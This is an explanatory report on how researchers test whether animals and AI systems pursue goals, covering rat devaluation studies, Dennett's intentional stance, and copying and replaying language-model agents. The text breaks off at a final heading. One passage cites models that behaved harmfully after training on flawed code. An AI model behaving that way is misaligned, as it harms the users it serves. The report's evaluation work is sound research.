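# Copying, resetting and replaying AI systems to test whether they pursue goals

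## What must be shown before a system is said to pursue a goal

Behaviour is goal-directed if it occurs because it tends to bring about an outcome, and changes when it would no longer do so or when the outcome loses its value. A rat that presses a lever for food may be pursuing a goal in this sense, or it may be pressing out of habit, much as people set off for the office on a day off. Psychologists have developed experiments that distinguish the two in animals. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now try to do the same for AI systems, some of which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Knowing what goal such a system pursues, if any, could help people predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried.

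In one respect an AI model is a better subject than a rat, because an experimenter can copy it exactly, return it to a saved state and run it again with one thing changed. Experimenters can therefore often find out what a model would have done if that one thing had been different, whereas they can only argue about what a particular rat would have done on a particular afternoon if the food had been on the other side of the cage.

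### The robot and the dock

Suppose a warehouse robot ends every shift at the charging dock on the east wall. It could be seeking the dock, or it could be driving east until something stops it. Both explanations predict the same route as long as the dock stays where it is, so watching the robot repeat that route won't show which is correct.

People tend to attribute goals even without enough evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) describes a 1944 study in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed volunteers a film of moving geometric shapes, and the volunteers could not help reading intentions into the movement. It also gives an older example from the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, whose fox-terrier pup, Tony, opened the garden gate by putting his head under the latch, lifting it and waiting for the gate to swing. Tony may have wanted to get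 out and known how, he may have pushed at the latch because he associated it with the street, or he may have lifted it just because it was liftable, with no thought of the road. Morgan's rule for such cases was never to credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain the act. Applying this rule means choosing an explanation without any new evidence, and a number of philosophers deny that the simpler explanation of an animal's behaviour is more likely to be true. It is better to test the explanations by changing something and observing what happens.

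*Hierarchical Action Control*, a paper on actions and habits, counts an action as goal-directed if its performance is sensitive both to a change in the causal link between the action and its consequences and to a change in the value of those consequences. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* expresses the same two conditions from the subject's perspective, saying that the behaviour should reflect knowledge of what the action leads to and that the outcome should be desirable at the moment of choice. For a system that moves, a change in the target's location should be considered separately.

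An experimenter could move the robot's dock to the north wall. The experimenter could also leave the dock in place and block the eastern aisle with a shelf, so that the robot can no longer reach the dock by driving east but can reach it by a detour. A third option is to start the robot with a full battery, so that it gains nothing by docking. Animal researchers call this last kind of test outcome devaluation. The behavior to expect in each test depends on the *candidate goal*, the outcome that an experimenter proposes as the system's goal and sets out to test. In the table, an orange lamp hangs above the dock and stays on the east wall when the dock moves.

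| What explains the robot's journeys | Dock moves to the north wall | Shelf blocks the eastern aisle | Battery is already full |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pursues a charged battery | Goes north | Takes another aisle | Stays at work |
| It pursues the dock for its own sake | Goes north | Takes another aisle | Goes to the dock |
| It pursues the orange lamp | Goes east | Takes another aisle | Goes to the lamp |
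| It has a habit of driving east | Goes east | Stops at the shelf | Goes east |
| It pursues a charged battery but cannot plan detours | Goes north if the way is clear | Stops at the shelf | Stays at work |

No single column separates all five rows. A robot that docks with a full battery fails the test for one candidate goal but behaves as we would expect if it had another.

The table also assumes that the robot can detect each change. If it cannot tell that the dock has moved, it will drive east whatever its goal is. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1991) made this point about animals in *How to read minds in behavior*, arguing that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa.

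The behaviour must also affect the outcome. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. No route is better than any other, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Similarly, if the warehouse floor sloped down to the dock from every side, arriving at the dock would not show that the system was pursuing it.

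### Running the same system again

The changes are easy to describe but hard to carry out on a single physical robot, which cannot go through the same past situation twice. A software agent can be made to repeat a situation closely enough. Only a few terms are needed to describe these tests.

Here, a *model* is a program that computes a response to an input. Its *weights* are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it responds. A large language model has billions of weights. It takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A separate step then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Because of this *random sampling*, the same question can get two different answers. The *context* is the text or other input available to the model during a run, including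 the record of its own earlier actions. Unless the model is allowed to keep files, that record is its only memory of what it has done.

The *environment* is whatever the system observes and acts on, such as a warehouse, a simulated maze or a folder of documents. A *run* is one complete episode in the environment. The *policy* is the rule, usually probabilistic, that the system uses to pick an action given what it has observed.

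One run is a single draw from the policy. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk through simulated grids, one step at a time, to a goal square. They ran each grid ten times and estimated the policy by counting how often the model chose each move. The model's token probabilities would have misled them, because once it had written out its reasoning, it gave the next move a probability close to one. That probability does not reflect how often the model would have chosen a different move if it had reasoned again from the start.

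A *copy* is a second instance with the same weights. It behaves like the original on average when given the same input and settings. A *reset* returns the system and its environment to a saved starting state, so nothing carries over from earlier runs. *Forking* a run means starting two or more continuations from the same saved point. *Resampling* means continuing a run many times from one point to estimate how likely each outcome is. *Counterfactual replay* means rerunning the system from a saved state with one thing changed, to see what it would have done.

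Suppose a language model controls the robot in a simulated version of the warehouse. The experimenter saves the simulation's state when the robot leaves the last shelf, copies it into two branches, moves the dock in one, and runs each branch fifty times. If the robot goes east 48 times with the dock in place and 4 times with the dock moved, the gap is too large to be due to chance, and only the dock's position differed between the branches.

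### Explanations that a test has to exclude

A *fixed habit*, in which a cue triggers an action regardless of its outcome, is the easiest rival explanation to describe. Showing that a system has a habit is harder, as *Hierarchical Action Control* warns. A robot that keeps acting the same way after a change may be acting from habit, or it may not have detected the change.

A *proxy* is something that usually coincides with the candidate goal, like the orange lamp. A robot that steers round obstacles to reach the lamp is pursuing a different goal from reaching the dock, and moving the lamp away from the dock can separate the two. But there is always another possible proxy, because any goal can be given an extra condition, and the two versions may call for the same behaviour in every situation that anyone has tried. Rajcic and Søgaard compare winning a tennis match with winning it by a certain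 margin.

*Lack of ability* does the opposite and hides a goal that the system has. In the grid experiment, the model chose an optimal move every time on open floors but only about 67% of the time in the most maze-like grids, probably because walls made the task harder rather than because they weakened the goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained small classifiers (probes) to reconstruct from the model's internal activity where it placed the walls, the goal and itself. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, as would happen if the model were heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. That figure should be discounted somewhat, because with only four possible moves, some wrong ones will fit an inaccurate map by chance. Across all moves, the reconstructed grids also matched the model's choices slightly less well than the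 real grids did.

The remaining rival explanation, *imitation of text*, applies only to systems that learned from human writing. A language model may send the robot to the dock because robots with low batteries do that in stories, manuals and game transcripts. Nobody has isolated this cleanly in the grid experiments, but one result suggests it. In some grids a key opened a door on the way to the goal, and the model fetched it every time. After the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, competed with the goal in the instructions. However, a learned preference for keys (a proxy) would produce the same numbers.

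Imitation is also the rival explanation that the three changes are worst at ruling out. Texts about robots describe them searching for a dock that somebody has moved and finding another way when the aisle is blocked, so a system that imitated those descriptions well enough would pass. Whether it would differ from a system that actually seeks the dock depends on what a goal is, and philosophers disagree about that.

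### Patterns in behaviour or states inside

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can work from its physics, from what its designer meant it to do, or from the assumption that it is a rational agent. In the third method, which Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, one works out what the thing ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett holds that if this method yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, the system has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense of the words.

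Dennett himself raises the obvious objection that the intentional stance works on anything. If we say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. He answers that everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing, and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. The same applies to the robot that always ends at the east wall. Until someone moves the dock, we can predict where the robot will end up without attributing a goal to it.

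A thermostat is harder to dismiss, since it does respond to the temperature. But the same device could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little in it ties its states to warmth. Dennett imagines adding an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do unaltered, and fewer other ways to interpret its states. This is a reason to test a system with many different changes rather than repeat one change many times. Bennett asks for something similar in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Saying that an animal wants food explains its behaviour when it unites many ways of getting food, triggered by different sights and smells, that no single mechanism covers, whereas one mechanism covers everything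 a thermostat does.

Dennett argues that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behaviour is an objective fact, so goals are not a matter of taste. In his example, Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone would still be missing something if they failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) later turned Dennett's idea into a formal measure.

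The main opposing view is *representationalism*, which requires the right internal structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that, for Jerry Fodor, to believe something is to have an inner representation of it, a sentence in a "language of thought", which is ready for use in inference and in choosing means to ends. Fred Dretske looked instead for inner systems whose function is to track features of the world. Both accounts concern belief, but the same requirement applied to goals means that a system with a goal must contain a state that represents the outcome and steers action towards it. *Belief* gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who comes to live among humans and behaves in every way like his neighbours. Someone who puts behaviour first will grant him beliefs on that basis alone, while a representationalist will want to know what is inside his head.

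Dennett expects that some version of the inner language will be found in human brains. A finite brain copes with an enormous variety of situations, so it must have some economical way of representing them, and language is the only model we have of how that could be done. He insists only that this would be a further discovery, because the pattern in the behaviour is real whether or not there is a matching pattern in the brain.

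The same test result therefore means different things to the two camps. If the simulated robot copes with every change an experimenter can devise, Dennett sees no further question about whether it has the goal. A representationalist treats the result as evidence of an inner state, and the evidence is stronger the harder it would be to pass without one. Language agents (programs that act on a language model's output) may already meet the behavioural standard. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that every viable behavioural theory credits them with beliefs and desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers the representationalist's worry that a model's outputs need not reflect any stable inner state. It replies that such states would be useful for many problem-solving tasks, and that whether AI systems have them is largely an empirical matter.

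Arghal and colleagues probed the model's internal activity and could locate the goal square to within two squares, on average, even in the largest grids. But when they edited that activity as though the goal or the agent had moved, the model's choices shifted only if they edited every layer at once. They had found information about the goal without identifying the internal state that guides the model's choices, which is what matters to a representationalist.

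Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that either approach can settle whether a system pursues a goal, because both need someone to specify the goal first, and the specification can always be finer. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett partly agrees, saying that when two sets of beliefs and desires predict a system's actions equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct. He thinks this problem is negligible for humans, because they interact with the world in so many ways that rival interpretations soon predict something wrongly. A model moving through a 15-by-15 grid lacks that range of interactions, so an experimenter may be able to show that it pursues the goal square rather than the key without learning whether an adjacent square would also satisfy its goal.

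## How animals are tested for goals, and what limits the tests

A hungry rat that is fed when it presses a lever learns to keep pressing. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists disagreed about what such a rat has learned. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, traces one view to Edward Thorndike, who held in 1911 that food strengthens a connection between a stimulus (the lever) and a response (pressing). A rat with only this connection presses because the lever is there, without expecting food. Edward Tolman argued in 1932 that the rat expects the food and presses to get it. Both views predict that the rat will keep pressing, and psychologists had no good way to distinguish between them until about 1980.

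### Making the food worthless

Adams and Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson summarise its three stages in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (2011). First, rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received a second kind regardless of what they did. Training was short. According to Nelson, the rats earned 50 rewards at one per press, then 50 more at an average of one for every nine presses. Next, away from the lever, the experimenters gave some rats an aversion to the food they had earned and others an aversion to the free food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again but received no food. Those with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed significantly less than the others.

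The free food makes the comparison fair. All the rats had learned to dislike a food they used to eat, so a general loss of appetite would have affected both groups. The groups differed only in whether the lever had produced the food they now disliked.

Researchers usually create the aversion with lithium chloride, a salt that makes rats feel sick. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, researchers let rats eat one food freely for 15 minutes and then injected them with the salt. On alternate days the rats got a different food and a harmless saline injection. The researchers repeated this two-day cycle five times. The devalued food was food pellets for half the rats and a sugar solution for the other half.

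Experimenters withhold food during the test so that the rat can't learn to press less by tasting the pellets. If pellets kept coming, a rat pressing only out of habit would taste one, find it disgusting, and press less from then on. Punishment would have weakened the habit, but the rat would appear to have been pursuing the pellets all along. When no food comes, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now disgusting.

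The two kinds of test can give completely different results. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had learned to avoid sucrose pellets pressed about as much as other rats while no pellets came, but less than the others once pressing produced pellets again. An experimenter who had run only the second test would have concluded that the rats were pursuing a goal. The second test is still worth running afterwards, because it confirms that the rats no longer wanted the pellets.

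Later experiments have reproduced the basic effect many times. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* compared rats with and without an aversion to the food under four drug conditions. Its statistics imply 64 rats in eight groups. Rats with the aversion pressed the lever much less overall, a difference that would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

### How training changes the answer

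In 1982 Adams gave one group of rats 100 rewarded lever presses and another group 500, then made half of each group averse to the food. Nelson reports that when Adams tested the rats without food, the aversion reduced pressing in the 100-press group but not in the 500-press group. All the averse rats pressed less once the food returned, so the heavily trained ones had also learned to dislike it. Their pressing had begun as a way to get food but had become a habit.

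Repeating an action may turn it into a habit, but exposure to the food also contributed to the change in Adams's rats. In another experiment, he gave some rats many free pellets with the lever withdrawn, then let them earn only as many rewards as the lightly trained rats had earned. They ignored the devaluation too. The rule for giving rewards also matters. Dickinson and colleagues found in 1983 that rats rewarded according to the number of presses stayed sensitive to the food's value, while rats rewarded for a press only after some time had passed did not. Under the second rule, pressing faster earns little extra food.

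Some studies find that long training does not produce habits. Colwill and Rescorla reported in 1985 that rats with several actions and several rewards stayed sensitive to devaluation despite extensive training. Klossek and colleagues think that having a choice preserves this sensitivity, and they tested the idea on 42 children aged three and four. The children touched pictures of butterflies on a screen to play clips from two cartoons. Half could choose between two butterflies on every trial, and half saw one butterfly at a time. Both groups saw about ten clips of each cartoon. The experimenters then showed one cartoon repeatedly until it became boring. When touching the butterflies no longer played clips, the children who had trained with a choice preferred the butterfly for the other cartoon, but those who had trained without a choice showed no such preference.

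A devaluation result therefore describes a particular animal after a particular course of training. We can't conclude from the rats with 500 rewarded presses that rats don't pursue food, or from the rats with 100 that a rat pressing a lever is always pursuing food.

### Breaking the link between action and food

Devaluation tests only one of the two conditions for goal-directed behaviour. *Contingency degradation* tests the other, which is that the animal responds to changes in what its action causes. The food stays as attractive as before, but it now comes whether or not the animal acts.

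The link between action and food can be measured as the probability of food when the animal acts minus the probability when it does not. If a pellet arrives in 5% of the seconds in which a rat presses and never otherwise, the difference is 0.05. If the experimenter also delivers pellets in 5% of the seconds without a press, the difference falls to zero. Pellets still follow presses as often as before, so a habit should persist for some time, but a rat that presses in order to get pellets no longer has a reason to press. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, animals in a typical experiment become less likely to perform the action.

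Free pellets could also reduce pressing because the rat is full or busy eating. Researchers control for this by training two actions and degrading the link between action and reward for only one. A full rat should perform both actions less, whereas a rat that knows what each action does should perform only the degraded one less. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* used this design with a lever to press and a tilting device to push.

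A harsher version of the test makes the action counterproductive. Dickinson and colleagues ran it in 1998 with rats that had earned either 120 or 360 rewards on each of two levers, as Nelson recounts. The researchers began delivering sugar solution at random times, about every 30 seconds, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Both levers still produced pellets. The rats with 120 rewards per lever pressed that lever less, while the rats with 360 kept pressing it. Long training had made the second group insensitive to the consequences of pressing as well as to the value of the food.

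### Mealworms and bumblebees

Insects are hard to test with these methods, partly because much of what they learn involves no action of their own. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets* reviews experiments in which an experimenter holds a scented paper to a thirsty cricket's antennae and then puts a drop of water to its mouth. The cricket learns that the scent predicts water, but does nothing to get the water. This is called *Pavlovian* learning, and it can lead an animal to approach a scent or a place even if the animal doesn't know that approaching achieves anything.

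Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2024), in *Goal-directed behavior in Tenebrio molitor larvae*, claim that mealworms' behavior is goal-directed. They put 27 mealworms in a Y-shaped maze with a slice of apple at the end of one arm. All 27 learned to enter that arm in at least four trials out of five, and 20 still did so the next day. The researchers divided these 20 into two groups of ten. In a separate dish, one group tasted lemon, which mealworms dislike, straight after eating apple, and the other group tasted it after eating wheat bran. The researchers then returned both groups to the maze, which no longer contained food. On the first trial, none of the apple-and-lemon group entered the arm that had held the apple, while all of the bran-and-lemon group did.

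The dispute is over whether the larvae turned into the arm to get apple or because of a Pavlovian attraction to the place. The researchers argue that the larvae were seeking apple, because the two arms looked identical, with no distinctive cue to attract them, and the apple appeared only after a larva had reached the end. The researchers also found in a pilot experiment that larvae with an aversion to one food still ate another, so a general loss of appetite is unlikely.

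These arguments are reasonable but incomplete. Larvae that had only lost interest in apple should have split about evenly between the arms, so a score of zero suggests that they were avoiding one arm. An animal could do this because it expects a bad result from turning that way, or because an unpleasant association has spread from lemon to apple and from apple to the place. Degrading the link between turning and apple would help to distinguish these explanations, but the experiment changed only the value of the apple. Dissegna and colleagues reply that it would be even more remarkable if a Pavlovian approach depended on the value of the food. That would be interesting, but it would not show that the larvae knew what their turn achieved.

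Even devaluing the food can fail in insects. In *Devaluation of sucrose 1 M*, a set of results from 319 honeybees, neither lithium chloride nor two other noxious substances reduced the bees' response to sugar. The test measures whether an animal stops working for a reward that has become worthless to it, so it can't be run if the reward keeps its value.

A team led by researchers in Finland tested bumblebees differently and published the results in *Science* in June 2026. The bees first learned that a blue artificial flower meant sugar. The researchers then put the flower on the ceiling of an arena that also held a small foam ball. The ceiling was too low for the bees to fly and slightly too high for them to reach while standing. About three quarters of the bees rolled the ball under the flower and climbed on it, as NPR reported in *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems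 like chimps and elephants* (2026).

The bees' success does not by itself show that they had a goal. Olli Loukola, the study's senior author, told NPR that bumblebees love rolling balls, and that the bees in this first experiment might have been playing. The team therefore hid the flower while the bees moved the ball. Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates* reports that 16 of 22 bees succeeded when they had to push the ball through an opening to reach the flower's side. When the flower had been above one of two hidden compartments, 23 of 30 rolled the ball into the correct one, although seven of the 23 had tried the wrong side first. Bees guessing at random would do that well in about one in 400 experiments.

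Random play cannot easily explain that result, but the bees' earlier experience might explain part of it. *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* (Prisco, 2026) describes an earlier stage in which the ball covered the flower and the bees pushed it away to get sugar. They had never put a ball under a flower, though, and Loukola calls them "fully naïve" in the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*. The experiments also do not show whether the bees wanted sugar or had come to seek blue things for their own sake. Making the sugar worthless before the test could distinguish these two explanations.

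### Differences between individuals

Adams compared rats that disliked the food with other rats that still liked it. If the first group happened to have lazier rats, it would have pressed the lever less for reasons unrelated to goals. Assigning rats to groups at random makes a large imbalance unlikely if there are enough rats. Using genetically identical animals would not necessarily remove the problem.

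The Amazon molly, an all-female freshwater fish, produces daughters that are clones of their mother. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, raised 31 clones, each alone from birth, with the same food and nearly the same water temperature. Starting at seven weeks, they measured how far each fish swam in five minutes, four times per fish. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in distance. Fish varied to a similar degree in two other groups, of 31 and 32, that had spent their first 7 or 28 days with siblings.

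The remaining 70% or so came from fish behaving differently from one measurement to the next. Two measurements of the same fish would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.3, so a single trial is weak evidence of how that fish usually behaves. Cloning did not make the fish noticeably more uniform, since Bierbach and colleagues had seen similar variation in a related species that does not clone itself. They suggest tiny differences in surroundings, differences in how genes are switched on and off, and chance events in development as possible causes. *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* points to processes before birth, which careful rearing could not equalise.

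Test results also vary between laboratories. In 1999 John Crabbe, Douglas Wahlsten and Bruce Dudek reported giving the same behavioural tests to the same strains of mice in three laboratories. Although they matched the equipment and procedures closely, some differences between strains depended on the laboratory.

### What earlier trials leave behind

Testing each animal under both conditions keeps differences between individuals from affecting the results, because each animal is compared with itself. But an earlier trial can influence a later one, which is called a carry-over effect. For example, the animal may be tired by the second test, or it may have learned in the first that pressing the lever no longer brings a reward.

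Researchers usually control for the effect of test order by *counterbalancing*, giving half the animals the tests in one order and half in the other. In *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze*, 32 rats each had two tests on separate days, with retraining in between. The rats filled up on the food they had learned to find before one test and on their ordinary diet before the other. The researchers varied the order across rats.

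Suppose each rat would press 20 times when it values the food and 10 times when it does not, but presses 4 fewer times in whichever test comes second. Rats tested first while they value the food press 20 times and then 6, a difference of 14. Rats tested first while they do not value it press 10 times and then 16, a difference of 6. The average of the two differences is 10, which is the true effect of valuing the food, although no rat showed a difference of 10.

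The average is correct only if the first test reduces pressing in the second by the same amount in both orders. A rat that presses 20 times for nothing has more chance to learn that the lever no longer works than one that presses 10 times. If pressing drops by 4 after the valued test but by only 2 after the devalued one, the two differences become 14 and 8, and their average is 11 instead of 10. Counterbalancing hides this error, and adding more rats does not reduce it. Using separate groups, with one test per animal, avoids the problem but brings back the differences between individuals.

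Even a single test changes the animal. The mealworms that still liked apple all entered the apple arm on the first trial, but over the whole test they chose it only 58% of the time on average, because they kept finding nothing there. The first trial is the most informative, and an experimenter can run it only once per animal. Retraining can restore the behaviour without erasing the animal's memory of the test.

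Long-lived animals accumulate especially long histories of testing. *EVApeCognition* collects 150 published studies of great apes from 2001 to 2019. The studies involved 81 apes. Each ape took part in almost 40 studies on average, and one took part in 122. An ape that solves a new puzzle may be using what it learned from any of the earlier ones.

### Small samples and a mapped fly brain

Primate researchers often have few animals available. In *Evidence for compositionality in baboons (Papio papio)*, 24 baboons took part but the analysis included only six, which the researchers say is comparable to other studies of primate cognition. Six others did not finish, and a technical fault made the results of the remaining 12 unusable. Those 12 had taken the stages in reverse order, so the study could no longer check whether order affected the results.

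With six animals, one exception can change the conclusion. If devaluation had no effect, each animal would be equally likely to press more or less afterwards, and all six would press less in about 1 of 64 experiments. At least five would press less in 7 of 64, or about 11%, which is too often for most researchers to accept that result as evidence of an effect.

Researchers can test more animals by pooling them across institutions. *Establishing an infrastructure for collaboration in primate cognition research* introduces the ManyPrimates project, which tested the short-term memory of 176 primates at 11 sites. But the primates came from 12 species, an average of about 15 animals per species. Testing at more sites also introduces the differences between laboratories that Crabbe and his colleagues found.

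In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with nearly 140,000 neurons, but a living fly still differs from the mapped fly and changes with every trial. Researchers can copy and reset a simulation built from the map to test what the simulated brain would have done in other circumstances. The results apply to real flies only if the simulation also reproduces what the map omits, such as how connections change with learning, and checking that requires experiments on living flies.

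## What copying and resetting an AI model hold constant

An AI model's weights stay the same until somebody trains the model further, whereas a fly's brain changes with every trial. An experimenter can therefore start every run with the same weights. But a system's past can also affect its behavior through things other than its weights, and an experimenter who overlooks them may compare runs that started differently.

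### Where a system keeps its past

A language model's reply depends on its weights, its context and a random draw, unless someone intervenes inside the model, as Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* Training changes the weights, and each step of a run adds to the context.

Many agents also keep memory files, notes that the system writes in one run and reads in a later one. These notes influence the model only when the system loads them into the context. The agent in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) keeps everything it learns in such notes. It experiments with business software by changing one field of a record and checking what else changes. If changing the quantity also changes the total, for example, it writes a rule linking the two fields. The language model itself doesn't change,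 so a copy of the model without these rules would have to learn them again.

The effects of past actions also remain in the outside environment. If the warehouse robot has pushed a box into the eastern aisle, the box stays there no matter how many new conversations the robot's controller starts.

| Where the past is kept | Does copying the weights copy it? | Does a fresh conversation clear it? | How an experimenter can restore it |
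|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No | Load the saved weights |
| Context | No | Yes | Give the model the same text again |
| Memory files | No | Not if the system loads them at the start | Put back the saved files |
| Outside environment | No | No | Reload a saved simulation; a real system may have no saved state |

Each copy also needs its own memory folder and its own simulated warehouse. Two copies that write to the same folder can influence each other, so their runs may not be independent.

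Experiments on learning also have to account for two other stores of information. The training procedure maintains running statistics that affect the size of each change to the weights, and it may save earlier experience to train on again. Neither store directly affects the model's replies, but a difference in either could make one copy learn faster than another.

### A copy without the history

Adams had to compare rats that disliked the food with different rats that still liked it. With an AI model, the experimenter can compare the model with itself as it was before. Schulz and Scheuber make this comparison part of their *cause criterion*, a standard for showing that a machine's history caused a change in it. The baseline is an identical copy that did not go through the history. The experimenter runs both many times under the same conditions. If their average behaviour differs by more than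 chance would explain, the history caused the difference.

Suppose the simulated robot has worked a week of shifts and now drives to the dock even when its battery is full. A copy that did not work that week stays at its task when its battery is full, so something in the week changed the robot's behavior. To find out which part of the week was responsible, the experimenter would need another copy that went through the same week with one feature removed.

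A fresh conversation can then show where the change is stored. If the robot goes back to working when its battery is full once its context and memory files are empty, the change was in the text it had been reading. If it still drives to the dock, the change is in the weights. Schulz and Scheuber call the two kinds of change *in-context* and *lasting*. In their example of an in-context change, the language model GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about a car accident or an ambush. Its weights never changed, so it would have given its usual answers in a new conversation. Their example of a lasting change comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models on flawed code and found that the models behaved harmfully in situations unrelated to coding.

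The distinction matters because most agents receive their goals as instructions in the context. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) warns that a model's answers about its own personality or morals apply to the model under a particular prompt and should not count as general properties of the model. Likewise, if an agent pursues profit after someone tells it to, the experiment has tested the model together with its instruction. The same weights may pursue something else under a different instruction.

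Testing in a fresh conversation can also give the wrong result. Schulz and Scheuber note that a trained change sometimes appears only when the input resembles the training data in format or wording. If the new conversation lacked that resemblance, a change in the weights would look as though it had been in the context, so the experimenter should try several kinds of fresh conversation before drawing a conclusion.

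Few studies have used the whole method. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 that applied psychiatric terms to a machine or induced a comparable state in one. Eleven met the cause criterion in full and 25 met it in part. Most had an identical copy for comparison but recorded only a questionnaire score or some other output, which does not show whether the model had lost an ability or was using it differently. Studies of goals face the same problem, since a robot that no longer reaches the dock may have lost the goal of getting there or forgotten the way. The counts are provisional because language models rated the studies and no human coder has checked the ratings.

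### Recording from the same neurons again

Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, concluded in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that his job was much easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every artificial neuron's response to as many inputs as he likes, without recording noise or the fatigue that occurs in connections between living neurons. If he misses something, he can go back to the same neurons, unchanged. A neuroscientist soon loses access to a given neuron, because probes have to come out, animals die and neurons change over time.

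Researchers in different places can also study the same network, an advantage Crabbe and his colleagues did not have with their mice. Olah and his collaborators all know that a particular neuron in InceptionV1, an image-classifying network, detects cars. When a colleague at another institution posted a picture made with the network, Olah could recognise by eye which neurons the colleague had used.

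Both advantages are smaller for the agents in this report. An image classifier responds to one picture at a time and keeps no record of the last one, whereas an agent reads its own earlier actions before choosing the next. The agent does not tire, but its context can still produce a carry-over effect within a run. Researchers can share the same network only if its owner releases the weights. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that outsiders can run behavioural tests on models whose inner workings are secret. Without the weights, however, outsiders cannot keep a copy to test again in five years.

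### Training copies under different rewards

Experimenters can also copy a model before training it and give each copy different rewards. Because the copies start out identical, this method solves an old problem in research on *learned helplessness*, which compares animals that may already differ. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave pairs of dogs electric shocks of the same number and length. One dog in each pair could end the shock by pressing a panel, while its *yoked* partner's panel did nothing. Most of the yoked dogs later failed to escape shocks in a box where they only had to jump a low barrier.

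Russell Church identified a flaw in such designs in 1964. Suppose that shocks distress some dogs more than others, and that the sensitive dogs press the panel sooner. A sensitive dog with a working panel then gets short shocks, while one in the yoked group, whose panels do nothing, gets long shocks whenever its partner is slow to press. The yoked group fares worse even if control itself makes no difference, and testing more pairs does not remove the bias.

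Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, adapted an earlier experiment on dogs to use copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Each copy played a game in which it made two choices between buttons A and B. One copy in each pair had a 90% chance of a reward after choosing B and then A, and a 10% chance after anything else. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. Both copies then learned a similar game with new buttons.

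Schulz carried only the weights over from the first game to the second. He cleared the prompt and reset the training procedure's running statistics. He also rescaled the weights without changing any answers, because the scale of the weights can affect how fast a network learns.

The copies whose rewards had depended on their choices learned the new game faster in all eight pairs. Their expected reward, after subtracting a small penalty for one of the choices, improved by about 4 percentage points more than their twins' did. But the two groups had also practised different choices. The copies with control over their rewards had chosen B and then A in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, compared with 634 for their twins. When Schulz trained further copies on the choices without the rewards, they gained much of the same advantage, so the result did not yet show that control mattered apart from practice.

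In a second experiment he fixed the choices in advance, so both copies in a pair trained on the same choices in the same order and received the same number of rewards. No experiment with dogs could match the subjects' actions so exactly. For one copy, every reward came after B and then A, while the other was rewarded on plays picked without regard to the choices. The first kind of copy again learned a new task faster, this time in all 16 pairs. Averaged over the early stage of learning, its probability of giving the correct three-part answer rose by 8.67 percentage points more than the other copy's.

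All 16 pairs came from one starting model, so the second result may depend on that model's peculiarities. Schulz also leaves open whether the advantage requires rewards that follow the model's answers or only training that keeps pushing the answers in one direction. The experiments measured how fast the copies learned, not whether they pursued anything. Still, they show that a history of rewards can leave effects in the weights that don't show in current behaviour. The first experiment's new game could require any of four answers, and on two of them the copies with control started behind their twins and then overtook them. Two copies that do equally well on a test of goals today may likewise respond differently to the same further training.

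The method could also show how a goal arises. An experimenter could reward one copy of the warehouse robot whenever it docks and give a second copy the same number of rewards at unrelated moments. If only the first copy later takes a detour to reach a dock that has moved, the link between docking and reward caused the difference.

### Retraining and the definition of an agent

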